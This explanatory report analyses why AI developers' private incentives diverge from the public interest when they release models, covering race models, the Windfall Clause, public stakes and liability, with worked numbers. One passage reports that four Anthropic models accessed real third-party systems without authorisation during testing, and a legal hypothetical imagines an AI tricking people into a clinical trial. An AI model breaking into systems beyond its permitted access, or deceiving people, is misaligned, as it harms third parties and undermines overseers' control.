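# Aligning AI developers' private incentives with the public interest in release decisions

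## Release decisions and why private and public interest part

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether to make a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model available, and when, to whom and in what form. It covers use inside the company, since a model can do damage before any customer uses it. The developer usually decides alone, and it keeps much of the gain if the release goes well, while other people bear most of the harm if it goes badly. Economists describe the same problem in factories that pollute rivers, and constitutional writers describe it in rulers who start wars that others fight. The worry is greatest for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, because nobody has yet seen what they do when many people use them.

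### The release options

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so it matters who has them.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Use inside the firm | Staff and the firm's own automated systems | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected partners | A few outside organisations, under contract | Yes, if the weights stay on the developer's servers |
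| Paid access | Anyone who pays, over the internet | Yes, though harm already done stays done |
| Open weights | Anyone, on their own machines | No |

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. According to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic switched both models off for all customers and restored them after the restrictions ended. Anthropic could not have switched them off if it had released their weights openly, because other people would have had their own copies.

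Internal use is the easiest option to reverse, but it can still cause harm. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes tests in which an outside partner's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Four Anthropic models got into real third-party systems without authorisation, in sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours. According to Business Today, Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

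*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how openly a developer that cares only about profit would release a model, on a scale from 0 (no release to the market) to 1 (weights, code and training data all public, with no limits on use). The developer weighs its share of revenue, the reputation it earns by being open, the costs of preparing and hosting the model, and a regulatory penalty, but not harm to outsiders. On these assumptions, the developer of a strong model prefers to keep it closed because it can sell access without anyone's help, while the developer of a weaker model often does better by opening it partly. Commercial interest therefore tends to keep the best models in a form that the developer can still withdraw. This protection is short-lived, because open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according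 to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### A running example

Suppose users would pay a developer $1bn for a model that gives them $3bn of benefit, leaving them $2bn ahead. Releasing the model also has a 1% chance of causing $500bn of harm, for instance through a cyberattack or an engineered disease. These numbers are invented and leave out the cost of running the model.

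The expected harm is 1% of $500bn, or $5bn. For society as a whole the price is only a transfer from users to developer, so the sum is

$3bn − $5bn = −$2bn.

A developer that pays for none of the harm leaves it out of its calculation. It gains $1bn from release, and would gain the same amount if the chance of disaster were 10%.

The $5bn is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision or the sale. The users' $2bn is not an externality, since users are party to the sale, but the developer does not collect it either. Society breaks even when the chance of harm is 0.6% ($3bn divided by $500bn). A developer that had to pay for all the harm would break even at 0.2% ($1bn divided by $500bn). Between those two figures, it would withhold a model that would benefit society. Private incentives can therefore lead a developer to release a model it should withhold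 or withhold one it should release, and making it pay for all the harm does not by itself align those incentives with the public interest.

The 1% has to be estimated. The developer can estimate it best, from its own tests, but much of what it knows or believes is private information, which a regulator cannot observe. Even an honest and well-informed developer may release too early, for three further reasons.

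### Rivals

The standard model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

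Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team stops trimming when the two are equal:

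s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses total safety and the risk is zero. With μ and e both at 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, eliminates the risk with two teams. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. With μ and e both at 1, if each of two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. Adding teams increases the danger in most versions of the model, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

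*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster ruins every team in this model. Developers cut corners even though they share fully in the harm. A race is therefore a separate cause of cutting corners from the externality, and it would remain even under a perfect system of damages.

The 2013 model has a single move, so nobody can see a rival slow down and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance until each decides to stop for good, with the risk of disaster growing as the leader advances. The risk comes from developing the technology, so the model fits use inside the firm better than sale to customers. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race goes no further than the point where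 another step, with the rival standing still, no longer raises profit fast enough to cover the added risk. It can end sooner, but not before the point at which a monopolist would stop. If the firms learn of a stop too slowly, neither ever stops in some outcomes. If they have too little trust in each other's good sense, every outcome ends in disaster, at least in the simplified setting used to study trust.

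This is consistent with the earlier finding on information. A weak team may become reckless if it knows how capable a rival is, but a team that knows its rival has stopped can safely stop too. A regulator that wants openness between firms should consider which kind of information they share.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Anthropic's position had not changed by the autumn. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share prospectus as saying that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does.

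Researchers disagree about how strong the incentive to race is. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a large enough prize for coming first makes firms deploy early, however big the shared catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race and partly because the prize may be smaller than people think. Both could be right about different races. The strength of the incentive depends on how much worse it is to come second, which no one has measured.

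In the running example, a rival changes the developer's calculation even without a grand prize. If another firm will release an equivalent model next month regardless, the public will face the 1% risk anyway. By withholding its model, the first developer would give up its $1bn and delay that risk by only one month.

### When one release is enough

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a case with no profit motive, in which every agent in a group wants the common good and any of them can act alone. If each follows its own judgement, the group acts more often than it should, because the agent with the most optimistic estimate of the action's value can act even if the others hold back.

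Suppose five developers hold the model from the running example, and each will release it only if it expects society to gain. The true chance of harm is 1%. Their honest estimates are 0.4%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 1.6%, which average exactly 1%. Four of them expect a net loss and hold back. The developer at 0.4% expects $2bn of harm against $3bn of benefit, so it releases. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (zachfreitasgroff, 2017) describes this five-person situation, in which four cautious people cannot stop one who goes ahead. If each developer has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk by enough to release, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five releases is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

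Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often paid too much because everyone else valued the item less. Experienced bidders know this and bid less to compensate. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents deciding on a release can likewise largely escape the problem if they allow for their own fallibility. The developer at 0.4% should ask why four competent rivals are withholding the same model. That helps if the developer can see that they are withholding it and wants to know why.

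The other objection, made in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, is that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good. The essay quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that their remedy, a principle of conforming to the group, does poorly when they test it against history. The concession is fair, but history contains few actions that one party could take alone, that nobody could undo and that might cost $500bn. Releasing open weights comes closest to such an action, because a developer that turns out to have been too optimistic cannot withdraw them as it could withdraw paid access.

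### Promises and the money behind them

A developer can promise to be careful when caution requires little sacrifice, but it has to keep that promise when a finished model is waiting and bills are due. Outsiders therefore need a credible commitment, which is a promise they believe because the developer either cannot break it or would lose a lot by doing so.

In its September 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to defining the safeguards for its fourth risk level, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the ASL-4 definition was missing. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy does set capability thresholds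 for ASL-4. The policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests that Anthropic had originally promised. The episode shows that Anthropic could rewrite its own commitment, though nothing in it shows that money was the reason.

Anthropic published a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. By then it had committed about $895.4bn, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Some of these contracts can be cancelled, but Anthropic owes large minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay by use, The Indian Express reports. Fixed costs and variable income make it harder to delay a release. However, thezvi notes that the company held about $131bn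 in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no danger of running out of money.

Press reports on the prospectus give no figure for the revenue lost by holding back a model, but they allow a rough ceiling. Anthropic took in $16.96bn in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3bn a week. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, which is about $1bn a week. Delaying one model by a week would cost far less, because most customers would keep paying for its predecessor. These figures are also revenue, not profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m in that quarter. Still, the $1bn in the running example is an ordinary sum for a firm of this size.

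The larger fear is falling behind competitors. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect it better against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports a warning in the company's filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing competitors. Lawyers write risk sections to cover every eventuality, so the warning is little evidence of how large these effects would be. In the same filing, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. That is roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn of its $33.24bn revenue, and stricter enforcement would put some of it at risk.

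### Reputation, customers and the cost of delay

Others argue that the market already punishes unsafe releases. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that safety sells because businesses want models they can control and understand. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, suggested that withholding the Claude Mythos model from the public could pay off in the long run. Customers can also punish a developer by spending less. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

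Concern for reputation could restrain the largest firms. In the running example, a developer facing a 1% chance of disaster will forgo the $1bn it would make from a release if the disaster would cost it more than $100bn in lost business. Investors expected to value Anthropic at around $1 trillion, so the prospect of losing just over a tenth of that would be enough. A start-up worth $10bn can lose at most $10bn, so its expected loss is at most $100m, and it will release for the $1bn.

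People must also be able to trace the harm to the model, which is hard with a cyberattack and harder with a disease. Customers must also care about harm to strangers, though they first notice whether the product works for them. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, but thezvi attributes this to weaker models, a problem with data retention, a strong rival and perhaps the season, and does not mention safety as a cause.

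Delay also harms people who have no say in the decision. If the chance of harm in the example were 0.1%, release would be worth $2.5bn to society, and each month of waiting would postpone those benefits. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the developer does with the time. Suppose three months of tests and repairs would cut the risk from 1% to 0.3%. The expected value of release to society would then rise from a loss of $2bn to a gain of $1.5bn, minus whatever users lose by waiting. A developer that doesn't pay for any harm would gain nothing from the improvement and would forgo three months of sales.

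Remedies for the gap between private and public interests fall into three kinds. Some change the developer's incentives, so that it loses when others are harmed or gains when society benefits. Some stage the release, so that the developer starts with a small group and observes the results before deciding whether to continue, pause or withdraw. The rest give others a say in the decision, from requiring the developer to hear advice before a release to requiring another body's approval.

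## Giving the decision-maker a stake in the common good

A developer would need less supervision if it gained when society gained and lost when society lost. Political writers made this argument about kings long before anyone applied it to companies, and they also found many of its weaknesses.

### Hobbes's king and Hume's knave

The classic statement of this idea is chapter 19 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argues that anyone who governs looks after himself, his family and his friends at least as carefully as he looks after the public. When the two interests clash, he usually prefers the private one, because passion is commonly stronger than reason. The public therefore does best where the two interests are most closely united. In a monarchy, Hobbes claims, they are the same, since no king can be rich, glorious or safe if his subjects are poor, contemptible or too weak to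 fight. A corrupt member of an assembly, however, may gain more from treacherous advice or a civil war than from general prosperity.

The claim that the king's interest and the public's are the same is the weak step, because a king who depends on his subjects' wealth can also get richer by taking more of it. Hobbes admits that a monarch may strip a subject of everything to enrich a favourite, and replies only that assemblies have more favourites. He is more careful about a king who inherits as a child. If the old king has named no guardian, Hobbes gives the job to whoever has the most interest in preserving the child's authority and the least to gain from the child's death.

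David Hume shared this low view of motives, but in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) he endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave and use the knave's self-interest to make him serve the public. He added that the maxim is "false in fact", because people are generally more honest in private life than in groups, where a man who serves his party can count on its approval and soon learns to ignore everyone else. Something similar could happen in a company whose conscientious staff congratulate one another on a launch that outsiders fear.

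Hume tests a constitution by asking, for each body in it, whether the division of power aligns that body's interest with the public good. The House of Commons of his day could have taken over the whole government by refusing to fund the Crown. He thought it held back because most members were individually better off under the existing system, in which the Crown had many offices to hand out.

Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume's essay, according to the National Constitution Center. His co-author James Madison built on the same idea in *Federalist 51* (1788). Madison wanted ambition to counteract ambition, so he gave each officeholder a personal reason to defend the powers of his office against the others. That scheme can work even if nobody's interest matches the public's. Jeremy Bentham wanted to join duty and interest within a single job. Under his 1791 prison plan, the contractor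 who ran the prison would pay a sum for each inmate who died, giving him a financial reason to keep inmates alive.

### How large a stake

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts with a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and will repair it, as a homeowner repairs bad wiring. Olson thinks the villager was half right. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, but one who settles down does better by taking a regular share and protecting the people who produce it. Most people in the territory of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. Feng had what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society large enough that he gained when it prospered. The villager forgot that a king who owns his country also owns, in effect, everyone's labour,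 and will charge as much for it as a monopolist would.

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this into a formal model. Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate its central rule. Suppose a ruler takes a share t of national income Y and spends G on public goods such as roads and courts, so that he keeps tY − G. One more dollar of spending raises national income by Y′, and he receives t × Y′ of that. He stops spending when

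t × Y′ = 1, or Y′ = 1/t.

Society as a whole would do best if spending continued until Y′ = 1, when the last dollar spent adds just one dollar to national income. A ruler with t = 0.5 stops when the last dollar still adds two, so he rejects projects that return between one and two dollars per dollar spent, even though they are worth doing.

A hypothetical example shows how much this costs. Suppose national income is 20 times the square root of public spending, with both in billions of dollars, and ignore how taxes reduce people's willingness to work.

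| Who decides | Public spending | National income | Income minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100bn | $200bn | $100bn |
| Ruler who takes 50% | $25bn | $100bn | $75bn |
| Ruler who takes 10% | $1bn | $20bn | $19bn |
| Ruler who takes 1% | $0.01bn | $2bn | $1.99bn |

The ruler with half of national income spends a quarter of the ideal amount, but society still gets three quarters of the possible net benefit, with $25bn going to him and $50bn to his subjects. This fits Olson's view that even a selfish ruler can do a great deal of good. If the ruler's stake were only 10%, most of the net benefit would be lost.

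The size of the stake also limits how much a group will take from everyone else. Under Olson's rule, a group stops when the last dollar it takes costs society the reciprocal of the group's share of national income. A ruler with half of national income stops when that cost reaches $2. A typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has no reason to stop until the cost reaches at least $100. McGuire and Olson prove that a majority with a large enough share of market income will take nothing for itself and provide the ideal level of public goods.

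All this assumes that the ruler expects to stay. Suppose a canal costs $1bn and adds $0.5bn to national income every year for ten years. A secure ruler with t = 0.5 collects $2.5bn in extra tax over the decade, so he builds it. If he expects to fall next year, he expects to collect only $0.25bn, so he doesn't. Olson adds that such a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in a year, and by repudiating his debts. He still takes half of national income, but he now behaves like a roving bandit. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why a king who cared about his heirs was better for them. A start-up that will run out of cash in six months is in much the same position as a ruler who expects to fall.

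### The same sum for a release

In the running example, a release earns the developer $1bn, gives users $2bn of benefit and causes outsiders $5bn of expected harm. Everyone except the developer is therefore $3bn worse off. Now give the developer a share s of everyone else's gains and losses. Its payoff becomes

$1bn − s × $3bn,

and it withholds the model if s is more than one third. If the chance of harm is different, the developer's breaking point moves too.

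| Developer's share of others' gains and losses | It withholds if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 33% | 1% |
| 5% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 20.4% |

A developer with a full stake will accept a 0.6% risk, the same as society should, because a full stake includes the users' benefit as well as the harm. A developer with a 5% stake will accept about seven times that risk.

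No company has a stake in society anywhere near one third. Some investors in AI companies come closer because they also own part of almost everything else.

### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds are called universal owners because they hold shares in nearly every listed company. If one company makes money by damaging others, a universal owner loses money elsewhere in its portfolio, so it should want the company to stop, even though stopping would reduce that company's profits.

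Suppose a fund owns 2% of the developer in the running example and 2% of every other listed company. The release earns the fund $20m. If half of everyone else's $3bn loss falls on listed companies, the fund loses $30m on its other holdings and would prefer that the developer hold back. The size of the stake doesn't affect this preference, because it scales the gain and the loss equally. Any fund with equal percentage stakes will oppose the release if more than a third of everyone else's loss falls on companies in which it holds shares.

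Such a fund should also oppose a race between developers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger comes from how much the teams mind losing, and an investor with equal stakes in two rivals has no reason to care which one wins. Competition authorities may object, because the same investor also has no reason to want the two firms to undercut each other on price.

A fund with 2% of the votes can rarely stop a release. If it campaigns against one, it pays for the whole campaign, while every other shareholder benefits from the result. The value of its portfolio is also a poor measure of harm. A cyberattack that closes factories will lower share prices, but the deaths of people who own no shares mostly won't. And an index fund can't own part of a developer whose shares aren't listed.

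### The Windfall Clause

A developer could promise the public a share of its profits instead of relying on investors. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose that AI firms commit, before any of them has a serious prospect of earning extremely large profits, to giving away part of any such profits. The rates work like income tax bands, with the bands based on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

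| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share of profits in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion. The firm owes nothing on the first $268bn, 1% of the next $2,412bn (about $24bn) and 20% of the remaining $2,320bn ($464bn). The total is about $488bn, just under a tenth of its profits. If the firm had a 1% chance of ever earning that much, they estimate that the expected cost at the time of signing would be about $650m, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

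This low expected cost is central to the legal argument. American directors must act in the company's interest, and courts judge a gift by what it was likely to cost when the directors agreed to it. But the expected cost is low because the promise will probably never take effect. Gross world product is now above $100 trillion, so a firm would owe nothing until its annual profits passed roughly $100bn.

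Even a firm in the top band would gain from every extra dollar of profit, as O'Keefe and colleagues intended. In the running example, it would keep $500m of the $1bn and bear none of the harm, so it would release the model whatever the risk. The clause therefore does little about the externality, though it may do more about the race.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds the promise to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the winner gives away part of its prize to causes that the losers also value, coming second hurts less. Let τ be the share of the prize that the firms pledge. Let d measure how much a firm dislikes seeing the money go to good causes, from 0 (as good as winning it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The pledge then multiplies the enmity between firms by

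(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

If two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If they pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk falls to 10%. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.59, because the lower risk more than makes up for the smaller prize. Both teams should therefore want to sign the pledge.

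A pledge of half the prize is far more than O'Keefe and colleagues ask for in most cases. Their $5 trillion firm gives away about a tenth, and with τ at 0.1 the risk in this example falls only from 50% to 46%. The clause would need much higher rates to make a race much safer, and its cost at signing would then no longer be small.

The clause in the model also takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a firm from being the only one to give its profits away, but a single refusal cancels the arrangement. Firms rarely want to withdraw after learning how strong their rivals are, but they might after winning. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a firm could use creative accounting to reduce what it owes or break its promise, and a firm earning several per cent of the world's income would be hard to take to court. They accept that a tax might be better overall, but the clause needs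 the agreement of individual firms instead of a political majority, and it allows the money to be spent in any country.

### Public shares in AI developers

Governments could also take shares in AI developers. In 2025 the US government converted $11.1bn of funding for the chipmaker Intel into a stake of nearly 10%, without board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*). In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. By July it had reportedly suggested a government-backed vehicle holding 5% of each major American AI company. Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*, which relays Financial Times reporting, values 5% of OpenAI at $42.6bn and adds that the plan would probably need congressional approval.

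Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much larger plan in June. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with at least $200m in annual AI sales. Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders's op-ed *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* also asks for equal representation on each company's board.

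TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gives the bill virtually no chance of passing and notes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, limits itself to a 10% stake in any public company. The Trump administration likes the general idea of a public stake but has not settled on a form. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

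Olson's ruler has a reason to look after society because he owns a share of its income. Public ownership plans reverse this arrangement by giving society a share of the developer's income, which gives the developer no new reason to look after society. Public ownership changes the developer's decisions only if the public's shares carry votes and somebody uses them well.

In the running example, a public that owns no shares weighs the $2bn benefit to users against the expected harm and accepts a risk of up to 0.4%. If it owns half the company, it also receives $500m from the release and accepts up to 0.5%. If it owns the whole company, it accepts up to 0.6%, which is the right limit for society. A public that profits from a release will therefore press harder for it, but here this only corrects for the fact that a public without shares ignores the developer's profit.

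That result holds only if whoever votes the shares counts the harm as well as the profit. A finance ministry that looks only at dividends will count a $500m gain and no loss, so it will favour the release at any level of risk, just as the developer does. Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. He is right about the shares, because the public would get them for nothing and their value can't fall below zero. But this also means that the shares give their manager no reason to fear a disaster beyond the loss of their value. Bentham's prison contractor had to pay when people died. To give a developer a comparable share in losses, the law would have to charge it for harm, for example through liability.

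A fund that owns part of the whole industry has better incentives than an owner of one company. Sanders's fund would gain $500m from the release. If there is a 1% chance of disaster, the fund should oppose the release if a disaster would cut its value by more than $50bn, or 0.7% of its $7 trillion. A serious accident could easily frighten investors enough to cause such a loss. The fund would also have a longer time horizon than a start-up short of cash, provided politicians could not spend its money before an election.

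The same fund would lose money if strict regulation made AI companies less valuable. Thubron reports that critics worry about the government becoming both shareholder and regulator. If the government held 5% of OpenAI, it would lose about $4.3bn on paper from a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, among other things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been raising the idea of public stakes with the administration since 2025. Thubron reports that Anthropic was not part of the talks about handing over shares, though AP describes it as open to similar ideas.

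Sanders's dividend would go to Americans, and his commission would protect Americans, but an engineered disease would spread across borders. Hobbes describes a similar situation in the same chapter. Rome governed Judea through a president, and however the Romans governed themselves, they ruled the Jews as a monarch because the Jews had no part in the government. Paying foreigners a dividend, as the Windfall Clause could, would give them a share of the gains but no say in the risk.

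## Charging developers for harm: liability, insurance and bonds

Public shares in a developer's profits do not make the developer pay for the losses it causes. Under liability, people injured by a release can sue, and a court can order the developer to pay. If the developer in the running example expected to pay for all the harm, release would earn it $1bn and cost it $5bn on average, so it would hold the model back. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that AI harms will be easier to trace afterwards than to price beforehand, which favors liability over a tax on the risk in advance.

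### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and put others at serious risk even when people take care. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

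Weil, a law professor, thinks negligence law doesn't cover the decision to release a model. When a driver hits someone, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether his trip was worth the risk to others. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the standard tests, without considering whether it should have released the model at all. If a user then got round the safeguards and ran a huge internet scam, the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to weigh that risk and to look for better safety methods than the standard ones.

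### When full liability stops a good release

Strict liability could hold back innovation, as critics worry, because developers rarely collect all the benefits of a release. If the expected harm in the running example were $2bn, release would leave society $1bn better off, but a fully liable developer would lose $1bn on average and so withhold the model. Weil's reply to the critics, that strict liability discourages a release only when the risks exceed the benefits, would be true if developers collected all the benefits.

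Weil expects customers to help cover the cost of liability through higher prices. If the developer could charge $2.5bn, it would release the model and users would still gain $0.5bn. It could charge that much only if rivals faced the same liability and if it could charge each user close to what the model was worth to them. Weil also wants governments to subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, and in this example a subsidy of just over $1bn would be enough.

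Another possibility is to charge the developer for a third of the harm, since it collects a third of the benefit. The developer would then release the model whenever the chance of harm was below 0.6%, which is also society's limit. But victims would have to get the other two thirds of their compensation elsewhere, and a court would have to work out what share of the benefit each developer collects.

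### Developers that cannot pay

A firm is judgement-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100m of assets. A nuclear accident that does billions of dollars of damage can cost the utility only $100m, so it may build a plant that it should not. If an accident has probability p and causes harm h, a firm with assets y has an expected liability of

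p × (y or h, whichever is smaller).

A developer with $20bn of assets therefore expects to pay 1% of $20bn, or $0.2bn, and still expects to gain $0.8bn by releasing the model. It will withhold the model only if it can be made to pay more than $100bn, the same threshold as for lost business.

| What the developer can pay | Expected liability | Its gain from release |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | $0.2bn | $0.8bn |
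| $100bn | $1bn | $0 |
| $200bn | $2bn | −$1bn |
| $500bn or more | $5bn | −$4bn |

The largest developers may be rich enough to compensate the victims of a disaster. Anthropic, for example, had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments when it filed its prospectus. But a disaster would also damage the developer's business, and victims would normally have to share its remaining assets with other unsecured creditors, such as suppliers of computing power. A developer could also shield its assets by putting a risky model into a subsidiary that has few of its own, unless courts let victims pursue the parent company.

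A developer with too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause also has less reason to make its model safer. In the running example, three months of tests and repairs would cut the risk from 1% to 0.3%, which reduces expected harm by $3.5bn. Under strict liability, this work would reduce the expected liability of the developer with $20bn by only $140m. Under negligence, if courts regard the work as reasonable care, doing it would remove the developer's entire expected liability of $200m. If the work costs $170m, the developer will do it under negligence but not under strict liability.

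Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule makes some firms take proper care when they are too poor for strict liability to do so. Under negligence, however, a developer that has run the tests can ignore the risk that remains.

### Damages for near misses

A court can't collect $500bn from a firm that has $20bn, but it can collect smaller sums after smaller accidents. Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when an accident could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe.

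He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks people into taking part. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2bn, which is divided among the hundred victims, so each receives $20m on top of the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

That award makes the developer face the whole risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 10% chance, the developer would have expected to pay only $200m, and the court would have to award $20bn to make up for it. A fuller formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, allows for this. The punitive damages for one victim are

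S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm that is too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. EP measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is the average of that measure across compensable injuries.

Near misses also have to be much more common than disasters. Weil estimates that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten, they probably won't deter the most extreme risks. The developer with $20bn would face the full $500bn only if there were 24 near misses for every disaster and each cost it the whole $20bn. Just over four per disaster would be enough to make the release in the running example unprofitable.

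American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Courts also dislike awards that are many times larger than the compensation, and in Weil's example the ratio is 200 to 1. State courts or legislatures could change these rules, but a jury would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. However, even a small error could greatly change the award, since raising the estimate in his example from 0.2% to 0.4% would add $2bn.

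Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the prospect of such awards might also lead developers to prevent small, revealing accidents without doing much about the large risk, so he would give heavy weight to the EP term. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing are the kind of incident that could give rise to a claim, if the owners of the systems the models broke into could show that they were harmed.

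### Compulsory insurance

Another of Shavell's remedies is to make firms buy liability insurance before they start a dangerous activity. A developer with $20bn would not choose to buy full cover. The premium would be at least $5bn, and 96% of it would pay for losses the developer would never have to bear. If the law required $500bn of cover, the developer would have to pay that $5bn before release, so it would not release the model. A developer whose model had only a 0.1% chance of causing the same harm would pay $0.5bn and release it.

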